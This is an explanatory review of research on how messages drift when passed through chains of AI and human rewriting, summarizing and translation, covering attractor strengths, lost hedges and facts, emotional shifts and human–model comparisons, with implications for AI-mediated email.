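Drafting and summarizing would each have their own values of *I* and *s*, but the two values of *s* multiply, as the stance percentages did in the earlier example. Some models of how opinions spread through a network use a similar equation.

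### Why good guesses also converge

A chain can lose the original message even if everyone in it reasons well. In *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021) ran a spoken version of Bartlett's method online. They illustrate how listeners choose between similar words with the sentence "I bought a bear at the farmers' market", where the first consonant of "bear" is unclear and the word might be "pear".

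Suppose the sound fits "bear" perfectly, with a score of 1, and "pear" slightly less well, with a score of 0.8. Before hearing the word, the listener gave "pear" a 90 percent chance in that sentence and "bear" 10 percent. These starting probabilities are the listener's prior. Multiplying each probability by the word's score gives 0.72 for "pear" and 0.1 for "bear". Dividing 0.72 by the total, 0.82, gives "pear" a probability of 88 percent. This way of combining expectations with evidence is called Bayesian inference.

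*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes chains of Bayesian learners, each learning from what the previous one produced. The chain converges to the learners' prior, as Griffiths and Kalish had shown in an earlier conference paper. Eventually, what the learners say reflects their initial expectations, and a listener can learn nothing from it about the first message.

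In an invented office, for example, everyone knows that 80 percent of schedule changes are firm and 20 percent are tentative. When people pass on a change, 10 percent of the time they make a firm one sound tentative or a tentative one sound firm. By the same calculation as for the pear, a colleague should be 97 percent sure that a change is firm if the wording is firm, and 31 percent sure if the wording is tentative. Each colleague chooses one reading with those probabilities and passes it on.

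If *p* is the probability that one person in the chain takes the change to be firm, the probability for the next person is about 0.37 + 0.53 × *p*. This is the earlier equation, with a fixed point of 0.8. If the change is really tentative, the first colleague has a 37 percent chance of taking it as firm, the second 57 percent and the third 68 percent. The probability keeps rising toward 80 percent, so later colleagues' beliefs come to reflect the office's usual pattern rather than the news, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

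Clearer wording slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If people word a change misleadingly only 1 percent of the time, the first colleague takes it as firm in 5 percent of cases and the second in 9 percent. When a message passes through only two steps, the speed of the drift therefore matters far more than where it would eventually end.

The result assumes that each learner hears from only one person and chooses readings in proportion to their probabilities. If learners hear from several people, or always choose the most likely reading, the chain can converge to something other than the prior. It is also uncertain how well the idea of a prior fits a language model. Training makes some texts more probable than others, but those probabilities aren't the same as a person's beliefs about the world.

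### Fifty rewrites in a row

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) applied the idea of attractors to AI. Other researchers had already run transmission chains with language models, but this study introduced a way to measure where texts were heading and how strongly they were pulled there.

The researchers chose 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, to cover a wide range of styles. A model received one text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. The next model in the chain received only the result, with the same instruction. Each chain ran for 50 rewrites. The researchers tested six models and ran every combination of text, instruction and model five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

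One starting text was an angry comment to a former online acquaintance. The writer, who had served in Vietnam, quoted insults about his service and called the other person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rewrites by GPT-3.5, the three instructions had led to very different texts:

- The rephrased version was a calm, two-sentence message ending a friendship. It kept the main complaints but dropped the quoted insults.
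- The "inspired" version was a paragraph in praise of empathy and genuine connections.
- The continued version was a farewell to a dead friend.

Even the rephrased version changed something important. The original says the other person was never a friend, but the last version says, "I need to end our friendship."

Perez and colleagues scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score after 50 rewrites from its score at the start. Their *s* is the slope for a whole chain, unlike the step-by-step *s* in the table above. They define an attractor's strength as 1 − *s*. A strength of 0 means the original differences between texts remain in full after 50 rewrites, and a strength of 1 means none remain. The fixed point, *I* / (1 − *s*), estimates where the texts would settle if the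 chains continued.

The study's strengths can't be converted into a figure for two rewrites, because the effect varied from one rewrite to the next. Toxicity dropped close to zero almost at once, while reading difficulty changed little in the first rewrite and greatly later. A strength of 0.5 means that half of the original difference is gone after 50 rewrites. If every rewrite had the same effect, each would remove only 1.4 percent of the remaining difference, and two would remove 2.7 percent.

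The strength of the pull depended on both the instruction and the property being measured. The table gives 95 percent credible intervals for the differences. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference.

| Stronger attraction | Weaker attraction | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Rephrase it | 0.22 to 0.42 |
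| Continue the text | Take inspiration from it | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration from the text | Rephrase it | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |

The three instructions differ in more than how much freedom they give, so Perez and colleagues also used a single instruction with Llama 3 8B and varied only the size of the requested changes, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again led to stronger attraction, except for length, which a request for radical changes doesn't necessarily affect.

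This fits the finding that when AI edits a single text, a request to correct grammar changes it much less than a request to rewrite it. It also suggests that drafting pulls messages toward similar forms more strongly than light editing does. When an assistant has to turn two lines into four paragraphs, the sender's words do little to limit what it writes.

Different models pulled texts toward different forms. Chains of GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. When two models took turns, the fixed point often fell between those of each model alone, but not always, so knowing how each assistant behaves alone is not enough to predict what a pair will do. If colleagues use different assistants, their messages may not converge on one form.

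A test of only one rewrite can also be misleading. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one rewrite, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

The four scores measure little of a text's meaning. A chain could keep the text's length, tone and difficulty while changing Thursday to Tuesday. The study also had no summarizing step and no people who might have corrected a draft.

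### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. The wording tended to alternate between two versions rather than settle on one or drift further and further from the original.

A human-written sentence described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a way to stop 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o mini had made this "a safeguard" against a majority "dominating the minority". The eighth version changed these words to "a protection" and "overpowering", and the ninth changed them back.

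To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. They used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Their score is 1 minus the average distance, so 1 means every version exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. An ordinary paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, equivalent to a score of 0.32.

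The cycle was hard to break. It continued when four different models took turns and when the researchers switched at random among four prompts. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o mini's score on longer passages only from 0.80 to 0.67. Other kinds of rewriting also produced cycles, including polishing (0.86), clarifying (0.83) and making informal writing formal (0.65).

The cycles were probably stronger because the program generated ten paraphrases in each round and kept the most probable one. When it chose among the ten at random, the alternation weakened. An email assistant that produces a single draft, with some randomness, may be less repetitive.

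These cycles also differ from the convergence that Perez and colleagues measured. Each sentence settled into its own pair of wordings, which shows that a text stops changing much but doesn't show that different texts become alike. Models with stronger cycles tended to preserve meaning better, and after the first round, most changes replaced words or phrases with synonyms. Most of the damage to the sender's wording may therefore come from the first rewrite, which is the only one many emails receive.

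Wang and colleagues argue that cycles arise in tasks that a model can reverse, such as paraphrasing or translation. Summarizing is not reversible, so their result gives no reason to expect that drafting and summarizing would return a message to its earlier form.

### What an attractor doesn't explain

If AI rewrites become polite, calling politeness an "attractor" only names the result and doesn't explain it. Sperber accepted this from the start. In his 1996 book, he calls an attractor a statistical construct that "does not physically 'attract' anything" (quoted in Buskell 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). The explanation has to come from what Claidière and colleagues call factors of attraction, such as human color vision in the case of "red".

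In language models, the likely causes of this pull include the training text, the ratings that developers use to improve answers, and the instruction the model is given. Perez and colleagues began to separate these factors by comparing two models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. This training seemed to strengthen the pull toward a common level of toxicity and weaken the pull toward a common level of reading difficulty. They suggest this is because people mostly agree in disliking toxic text but differ in how difficult they want a text to be.

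"Attraction" also has several meanings. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that Claidière and colleagues define it so broadly that it covers any directional change, including selection. They would keep the term for cases where people reconstruct what they pass on. Buskell finds four uses of "attractor" in the literature: a pattern in how individuals change things, a point around which versions cluster, a version that becomes more common, and a state in which a population settles.

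A population can cluster around a form that individuals don't drift toward. Buskell shows this with a model of smoking from Claidière and Sperber's *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (2007). In the model, each new smoker picks an older one to learn from, and tends to drift toward 5 or 25 cigarettes a day. New smokers also prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. If that preference is strong enough, the population clusters around 10. Similarly, if a company's emails start to sound alike, AI rewriting may be the cause, but employees may also be choosing to copy a style they think their managers like.

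Perez and colleagues use "attractor" in the last of Buskell's four senses, for a state in which texts would settle. Their method finds an attractor whenever the slope of the fitted line lies between −1 and 1, and it found one for all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property. An attractor's strength and position are therefore more informative than its existence. To check whether their estimates could predict later texts, the researchers calculated fixed points from the first 10 rewrites alone and compared them with the texts after 50. They judged from the graphs that the two agreed well.

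Both AI experiments used only models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may preserve more of a text or pull it toward different forms. In the older study, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, which is a slight sign of improvement. But GPT-4o mini was also among the models that fell into clear paraphrasing cycles, so weaker attraction on those four scores did not keep its wording varied.

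## What long chains of AI relays show

The attractor experiments scored tone, length and wording. Other experiments tracked which facts, hedges, viewpoints and feelings reached the end of a chain. Most of these chains were much longer than the two steps of an email exchange.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 relays of one Google model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran each chain 100 times. At every relay, they gave a fresh copy of the model only the previous version and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." After the last relay, they instructed the model to share the result with a human reader instead.

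The word "important" strongly affects the results because it encourages the model to leave something out each time. The setup is closer to 100 assistants summarizing an email in succession than to one assistant expanding it and another condensing it.

### Which facts lasted

The first text was a made-up news article of 195 words, in which the city of Riverside decides to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 elements in it, including names, dates, figures, quotations and hedges. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 elements remained and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Nearly all of the loss happened in the first 20 relays. Semantic similarity to the original was still 0.78, so the score again overstated how complete the text was.

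The half-life in the table is the number of relays after which half of the elements of that kind had disappeared.

| Kind of content | Left after 100 relays | Half-life in relays |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organizations, sums of money, quantities | 50% or more | Over 100 |
| Vote counts, dates, people's names | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |

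The ranking is based on one article, and some categories contain only one element. The only place name is Riverside, which survived in every run, but a story about a city's libraries is hard to retell without naming the city.

The article has only two hedges, and both are attached to doubts about the project. A councilman says the budget is "likely to increase", and the mayor acknowledges concerns about other priorities. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer from the quick loss of hedges that tentative claims arrive sounding certain. But claims such as the councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic also had a half-life of one relay, so the model may often have dropped the whole objection along with its hedge. The reader would then not know about the objection. Priya's summary was worse because it kept the claim about Thursday and dropped only the "probably".

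The final instruction to write for a human barely changed the number of elements, because the model had only the shortened text to work from.

Medical notes similarly kept their gist but lost details after only five rewrites. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), researchers had a model repeatedly rephrase clinical notes and trained other programs on each new version. The programs predicted whether a patient would return to the hospital about as well as before, but with each rewrite they got worse at assigning the right diagnosis codes, which depends on fine clinical detail.

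### Certainty moves toward the middle

For their second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. They described the connection as "speculative" in the most cautious version and weight loss as "a biological certainty" in the boldest. On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten scored close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

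The cautious texts became more confident, by up to 1.78 points, and the bold ones became less confident, by up to 2.60. A long chain of this kind therefore makes messages with different levels of certainty harder to tell apart. If one engineer writes that a bridge might have a crack and another writes that it will collapse, both could end up sounding moderately concerned. Readers in a follow-up experiment rated the relayed versions as more credible than the originals.

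All ten texts were about sweeteners, so there are two possible explanations. Gemini may give any text its usual level of confidence, or it may have shifted these texts toward the views of sweeteners in its training data. The boldest version also makes the plainly false claim that sweeteners have eliminated the need for sugar, so toning it down made it more accurate. Repeating the test with well-supported and poorly supported claims on several subjects would help separate the two explanations.

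The researchers scored certainty only at every tenth relay, so the study shows how certain the texts were by the end but gives no figure for the first two relays.

### Viewpoints and competing arguments

The third study used a balanced text about how organizations should handle personal data. It presented three viewpoints, which stressed the benefits of wide access, the risks of misuse, and public trust. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 of the three viewpoints remained, and most of the loss again occurred in the first 20. All the original texts acknowledged that every approach involves trade-offs, but only 59 percent of the final ones did.

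The original had no numbered lists or bullet points, while the final versions averaged 1.13 such structures. According to a model used as a judge, the texts had also moved from reporting what people think toward providing a framework for understanding the issue. They still did little to recommend a position, averaging 1.88 out of 5 for advocacy.

In an invented office example, "Finance wants to wait, but Sales wants to launch in May" might become "Launch timing involves two considerations: cost and revenue." The summary is still balanced, but the recipient no longer knows whom to talk to.

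The 0.91 figure probably exaggerates the loss somewhat. The researchers counted a viewpoint as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, so a good paraphrase without those keywords would count as missing.

In the fourth study, each text contained four arguments about a public debate, two strong and two weak. One debate was about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes, and the other was about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. The researchers labeled the arguments strong or weak based on earlier research on persuasion and had a model check the labels. They also sent each argument by itself through separate chains. The table shows how much of an argument's marked wording remained after 100 relays.

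| Argument | Strength | Sent alone | Sent with three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Strong | 18% | 27% |
| Physical safety | Strong | 28% | 29% |
| The university's reputation | Weak | 38% | 15% |
| Environmental benefits of denser housing | Weak | 34% | 14% |

When strong and weak arguments shared a text, 25 percent of the wording of the strong arguments survived, compared with 14 percent for the weak ones. When each argument had its own text, the survival rate for strong arguments was only 4 percentage points higher in the housing debate and was 2 points lower in the university debate. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well, so the model showed little political bias.

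These results support the earlier idea that content units compete for room. The environmental argument was the same in both conditions, but much less of it survived when the model had three other arguments to choose from.

The order of the arguments may also help explain why the strong ones lost less to competition than the weak ones (3 points versus 15). In both texts, the strong arguments came first and third and the weak ones second and fourth, and the tests of Apple's summaries suggest that earlier paragraphs have an advantage. The difference could also be chance, since there were only four arguments of each kind.

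### Feelings, and the step that addresses a person

The last study used five versions of a social media post about leaving a job, taking a new one and moving to another city. They ranged from a flat announcement to excitement in capital letters. A model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. Over 100 relays, the most intense post's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the second most intense post's rating fell from 5.05 to 1.50. The second post ended up rated below a mildly emotional one, which fell from 3.16 to 1.83.

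A second set of posts expressed five emotions. After each chain, a model decided which of the five best described the text. The table shows the share of posts that kept their original label.

| Original emotion | After 100 relays | After the step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most of the hopeful posts had become joyful by relay 100, and most of the disgusted ones had become hopeful or anxious. Anxiety and anger stayed almost unchanged through the relays until a single step in which the instruction mentioned a human. After that step, the model classed 55 percent of the originally anxious posts and 37 percent of the angry ones as hopeful.

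The posts also became more positive at the final, human-facing step, but the paper's two tables disagree about their scores before it. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the table for this step shows the anxious posts rising from 2.55 to 5.14. The table of changes over the 100 relays has them ending at 2.05, so their score rose at the final step whichever figure is correct. The tables also disagree about the posts that began with disgust, with scores of 4.09 in one and 4.93 in the other.

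This may be the chain result that matters most for email, because a summarizing AI always writes for a person. If a colleague writes that they are frightened of missing a deadline, a summary that says they are looking forward to the challenge would hide a request for help.

Several features of the test make it uncertain whether that would happen. The model had to choose among five emotions, with no neutral option, so it might label a bland post about a new job hopeful simply because the other labels fit less well. The anxious posts had already gone through 100 relays. The final instruction changed the audience but also dropped the request for the important parts. A better test for email would give a summarizing AI fresh, anxious messages and vary only whether the instruction mentions a human.

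### From 100 relays to two

Half-lives can help estimate how much content survives a much shorter chain. If half of some kind of content remains after *h* relays, and every relay keeps the same share of what it receives, that share is 2^(−1/*h*), and two relays together keep 2^(−2/*h*) of the original content.

| Half-life | Left after one relay | Left after two relays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 relay | 50% | 25% |
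| 3 relays | 79% | 63% |
| 7 relays | 91% | 82% |
| 57 relays | 99% | 98% |

By this estimate, two relays would remove three-quarters of the hedges in the library article and leave the most durable dates, names and vote counts almost unchanged. If email follows a similar pattern, a hedge such as "probably" is much more likely to be lost than a detail such as "Thursday".

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the share of content kept was not the same at every relay. If content with a half-life of 7 relays decayed steadily, only 0.005 percent of it would remain after 100 relays. In the experiment, at least 25 percent remained for every kind of content with a half-life between 7 and 57 relays. The early relays removed the content that was easy to lose, and the later ones changed little.

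The estimate for hedges is especially uncertain. The method can't record a half-life shorter than one relay, so the first relay may have removed far more than half of them. The hedges that survived may also be the kind the model tends to keep, so the second relay would remove fewer than the formula predicts.

Both relays in the calculation also select content, whereas in two-ended AI mediation the drafting AI usually expands the message and only the summarizing AI selects. The one-relay column is therefore the closer comparison for the summarizing step, though it doesn't account for content the draft had already lost or for added content that competes with the original for selection.

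A different experiment measured results after both two steps and twenty. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields and then undo each edit. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe would lower the score far more than reordering the ingredients.

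The table shows the three best models. The last column gives what each model's loss after two steps would have been if it had lost a constant share at each step until step 20.

| Model | Score after 2 steps | Score after 20 steps | Loss after 2 steps | Loss after 2 steps at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
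| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

All three lost more in the first two steps than you would estimate from their results after 20 steps, so using a long chain's results to judge a short one can make the short one look safer than it is. Losses may have slowed in later steps partly because of the study's design, since most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits and the models had to repeat some of them.

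Scores after two steps don't reliably predict scores after twenty. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two steps, at 91.5 and 91.1, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. The two-step scores are more relevant to email, but even these are hard to apply because the documents were thousands of tokens long and the edits were more complicated than polishing a message. Laban and colleagues also found that the damage came mostly from a few severe errors, so an average loss of 5 percent may mean that most documents were nearly perfect and a few had serious mistakes.

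### Translating back and forth

A translator is supposed to keep everything, so translation chains show what happens when models have no reason to leave anything out. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times.

In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had translated the story into Thai and back twice, the load was a single slab and the car was only damaged. After ten round trips, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 remained through the whole chain, but it changed from the car's value to a fine and then to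 compensation.

The researchers measured factual accuracy by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each small factual statement in a translation against the original text. With Llama on news articles, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, and with Mistral 7B it fell more than five times as fast. The researchers suggest that models do worse with languages that are less common in their training data. In a harder version, two models shared the translating, and each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only about 5 percent of the statements in the text still agreed with the original.

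This measure detects false statements but not omissions, so a translation that left out half of the story could still score well if the rest was accurate.

The model's temperature, which controls how often it picks a less likely token over the most likely one, made a large difference to accuracy. In French chains with the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, accuracy fell fastest and was still falling at the end.

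More of the original also survived as the prompt became stricter. Mohamed and colleagues compared a bare request to translate, a request to preserve all the meaning, and a longer prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. This seems to conflict with the experiment on scientific summaries, in which an instruction to avoid inaccuracies usually made the summaries worse. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a model has to omit details to summarize a text but not to translate it.

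Combining models didn't have a consistent effect. In French, Llama and Mistral together did slightly worse than either alone. In Thai, the pair did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. When the task was to rephrase English news articles, Llama alone stayed closest to the originals, and a mixture of three models drifted furthest. All of these models were small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters.

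In a follow-up, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely token, the sentences soon began repeating in short cycles, as in the earlier paraphrasing experiment. With some randomness in that choice, the models produced many more versions. Alternating between GPT-4o mini and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash still led to repeated sentences.

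Whole paragraphs rarely came back word for word within 50 rounds, although single sentences inside them often did. An email of several paragraphs is therefore unlikely to settle into an exact cycle. The study counted distinct sentences rather than correct facts, so it doesn't show whether the newer model was more accurate.

### What the instruction asks for

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines studies that use groups of language models to imitate human societies, and argues that many of their results come from the instructions. One of the studies it repeated was a 2025 telephone game in which 15 copies of a model were asked to pass a message along "as accurately as possible". Removing only that request for accuracy changed the loss along the chain.

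The replication used GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 20 texts and 100 chains for each of three conditions. One kept the original instruction, one removed the request for accuracy, and one told the model to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the request for accuracy, semantic similarity to the first message fell significantly faster than with the original instruction. These chains did not differ significantly from those with the request for inaccuracy, but the test came fairly close to finding a difference (*p* = 0.079), so the two conditions may not be equivalent. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and semantic similarity scores don't measure factual accuracy.

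The paper concludes that the earlier experiment's high accuracy came from its prompt. The same reasoning applies to chains that lose a lot of information. Ghafouri and Ferrara's model dropped two-thirds of the facts under an instruction that invited it to drop some, so their result reflects the instruction as well as the model. "Relay the message" is also an instruction, so no chain can show how a model behaves without one. In an email product, the company writes most of the instruction, and usually neither the sender nor the recipient sees it.

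A chain of AI relays can preserve almost everything if the model is capable and is told to keep everything. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote work briefs containing 12 facts each, such as who owns a task, how many days remain and what is forbidden. Each model in a chain of six had to pass on the complete brief. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97.3 percent of the facts remained after the sixth relay, whether the brief was in prose or in one of several structured formats. All of the facts survived when the brief was in ordinary prose and the model was told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly.

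Zeng also gave the model the extra task of explaining at each relay which item was most urgent. The messages became 24 to 53 percent longer, but the share of facts that survived hardly changed.

The same chains with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61 and 82 percent of the facts. The first relay alone lost between 4 and 24 percent, depending on the format. This could matter for summaries generated on a phone, which has less room for a large model, though current phone models may be much better than this one.

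Zeng's briefs are easier to relay than most emails because they consist almost entirely of facts, with no small talk to filter out or delicate tone to preserve. The strong result also comes mainly from one model, although a partial repeat with another produced similar results. Even so, it shows that AI relays don't inevitably destroy a message. Zeng concludes that large losses require either a weak model or a task that transforms the content.

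Drafting and summarizing are both tasks of the second kind. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme example: three AI steps turned a technical product report into an advertisement. GPT-5 rated the change in meaning on a scale of 1 to 10, and the averages for five groups of runs ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. An advertisement is supposed to leave out most of a technical report, so these scores partly reflect changes that the task required.

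Careful instructions are also of limited help when the model can no longer see the information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* also graded the notes from its handoff experiment. Notes by GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, contained 24 percent of a task's hidden rules when it wrote from the previous note and its latest attempt, and 47 percent when it wrote from the full record. Instructions to record evidence, or to keep a list of what had been confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

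Accurate relaying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one halfway through some of the Qwen chains. Three relays later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format. In matching chains without the replacement, the right name remained in 86 to 100 percent. Nothing in the message showed which name was correct, so the model passed on both about equally well. Likewise, nothing in Priya's email shows that the Wednesday deadline is made up.

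## What people in the chain catch and miss

A person passing on a message might notice something that looks odd and ask about it. The manager could have spotted the made-up deadline in the draft, and Priya could have asked whether the move to Thursday was certain. But people also forget, embellish and skim, so anyone criticizing AI should compare it with how well people pass on the same material.

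### People and models summarizing the same paragraphs

Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, built 700 chains from more than 200 paragraphs of news, medicine, law, science and Wikipedia. In the human-only chains, five people in turn wrote a summary of 50 to 60 words, and each saw only the previous person's version. In the AI-only chains, a model did this five times. The mixed chains had two steps. Either a person summarized the paragraph and Llama 3 8B, a small model, summarized the result, or the model went first.

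The researchers introduced three measures, each averaged over the steps of a chain. Lower scores are supposed to be better.

- The Information Degradation Rate is 1 minus the similarity between each version and the one before it.
- Meaning Preservation Entropy is meant to capture uncertainty about which of the original facts remain. A fact with probability *p* of having survived a step adds −*p* log *p* to the score.
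- The Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index is 1 minus the probability, according to a language model, that the original text supports the new version.

The paper illustrates the last measure with a sentence naming the virus that causes COVID-19. A good paraphrase gets a support score of 0.95, and a later version that names influenza as the cause gets 0.10. The index for the chain is the average of how far each score falls below 1, which is (0.05 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.475.

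| Who wrote the summaries | Steps | Degradation rate | Entropy | Hallucination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Gemma | 5 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Saba | 5 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Compound Beta | 5 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| A person, then Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, then a person | 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

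Over five steps, people changed the text more than any of the models and produced 1.6 to 3 times as much unsupported content. The paper's conclusion states that AI-only chains drifted most, but its table shows the opposite. The paper also mentions chains that combine different models but gives no separate results for them.

The entropy column is hard to interpret because −*p* log *p* is zero both when a fact has certainly survived and when it has certainly disappeared. A chain could therefore get an excellent score by deleting everything. Similarly, the hallucination index penalizes content that the original doesn't support but not missing content, so a summary could drop Priya's cost slides without penalty.

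The paper's main claim about the mixed chains is that meaning tends to be preserved well when a model refines a person's summary. These chains scored 0.20 for unsupported content, much better than the 0.54 for people alone, but they had two steps rather than five. Chains with the model first and the person second did about equally well. The paper doesn't give scores for the human summaries before the model revised them, so readers can't tell whether the model improved them.

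Acharjee and colleagues suggest that the model can use its knowledge of common language patterns to restore content the person left out. But Llama saw only the summary, so anything it restored was a guess.

### Retelling from memory

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) found an even larger difference between people and AI. They used 116 short stories, each retold three times in a row. People had to read a story for at least 40 seconds, then retell it in their own words on the next page. An early version of ChatGPT got the same instructions. In every round, 55 to 60 percent of the words and concepts in the human retellings were new. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in the first round and changed little after that.

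One story is about a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild. He likes to talk politics with his neighbors, who get away by saying they have work to do. After three human retellings, the grandchild was ill, and the wife preferred to be with him because she and her husband were fighting about politics. ChatGPT kept much more of the plot, but it wrote that the neighbors declined to talk "due to work", which turned their excuse into the real reason.

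The human version is far less accurate, but anyone who knew the family would notice the mistake immediately. Even the old man could miss the mistake in ChatGPT's version, because it matches what the neighbors told him.

People also used negations about twice as often as ChatGPT did (1.01 percent of words compared with 0.47 percent). These counts don't measure how often a phrase like "not confirmed yet" lost both its "not" and its meaning, because a writer can avoid a negation without changing the meaning, as ChatGPT did with "decline".

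Both studies are poor guides to how people pass on emails. Breithaupt's participants, like Bartlett's, worked from memory, while ChatGPT had the text available. A colleague who wants to pass on a message often forwards it, which preserves every word. People do retell emails in meetings and corridors, and an AI summary may well be more accurate than those retellings. But in Priya's exchange, the AI tools replaced a typed note she could have read herself, not a human retelling.

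### Biases that people and models share

People and models also tend to keep some kinds of content more than others. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) took stories from five earlier studies of people and had ChatGPT summarize them in three-step chains, with five chains per study. They used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

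The biases matched those in the human studies. In a story about a flight to Australia, ChatGPT kept more of the negative events than the positive ones. The story also included ambiguous details, such as a man "taking" an old woman's bag, who could have been helping her or robbing her, and the summaries mostly made these details negative. In a description of a running shoe, ChatGPT kept the warning that the straps could cause sprained ankles more often than the information that the fabric might smell. It also favored gossip over neutral facts, and details that fit gender stereotypes over those that didn't.

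Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that models pick up these preferences from text that people wrote and chose to pass on. A preference isn't always harmful, since someone buying running shoes probably should hear about the ankles first. It can also be hard to detect, because a reader who shares it would find the selection natural.

In the human study of stereotypes, people early in the chain favored details that went against the stereotype, and stereotypical details had an advantage only over the whole chain. ChatGPT favored the stereotypical details from its first summary. A single AI summary may therefore be more likely than a single human retelling to lose the surprising part of a message, but the evidence is a single story about a couple giving a dinner party.

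Most of the change happened in the first step for both ChatGPT and people, so the bias doesn't need a long chain to appear. But its direction may differ between models. In the 2026 relay experiments, Gemini turned many anxious posts into hopeful ones when it wrote for a human reader, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for bad news. However, one study counted events while the other classified tone, and the models are three years apart.

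### What readers noticed after 100 relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara followed each of their relay studies with an experiment on about 200 readers recruited online. Each reader saw only one text, either the original or a version that had gone through 100 AI relays and a final rewrite for a human. Those who read the relayed version had to judge it without knowing what the original contained, much as Priya does.

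The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, except for the first row.

| Text | What readers reported | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story about libraries | Correct answers to factual questions | 81% | 42% |
| News story about libraries | It gave enough information | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Cautious text on sweeteners | It was credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
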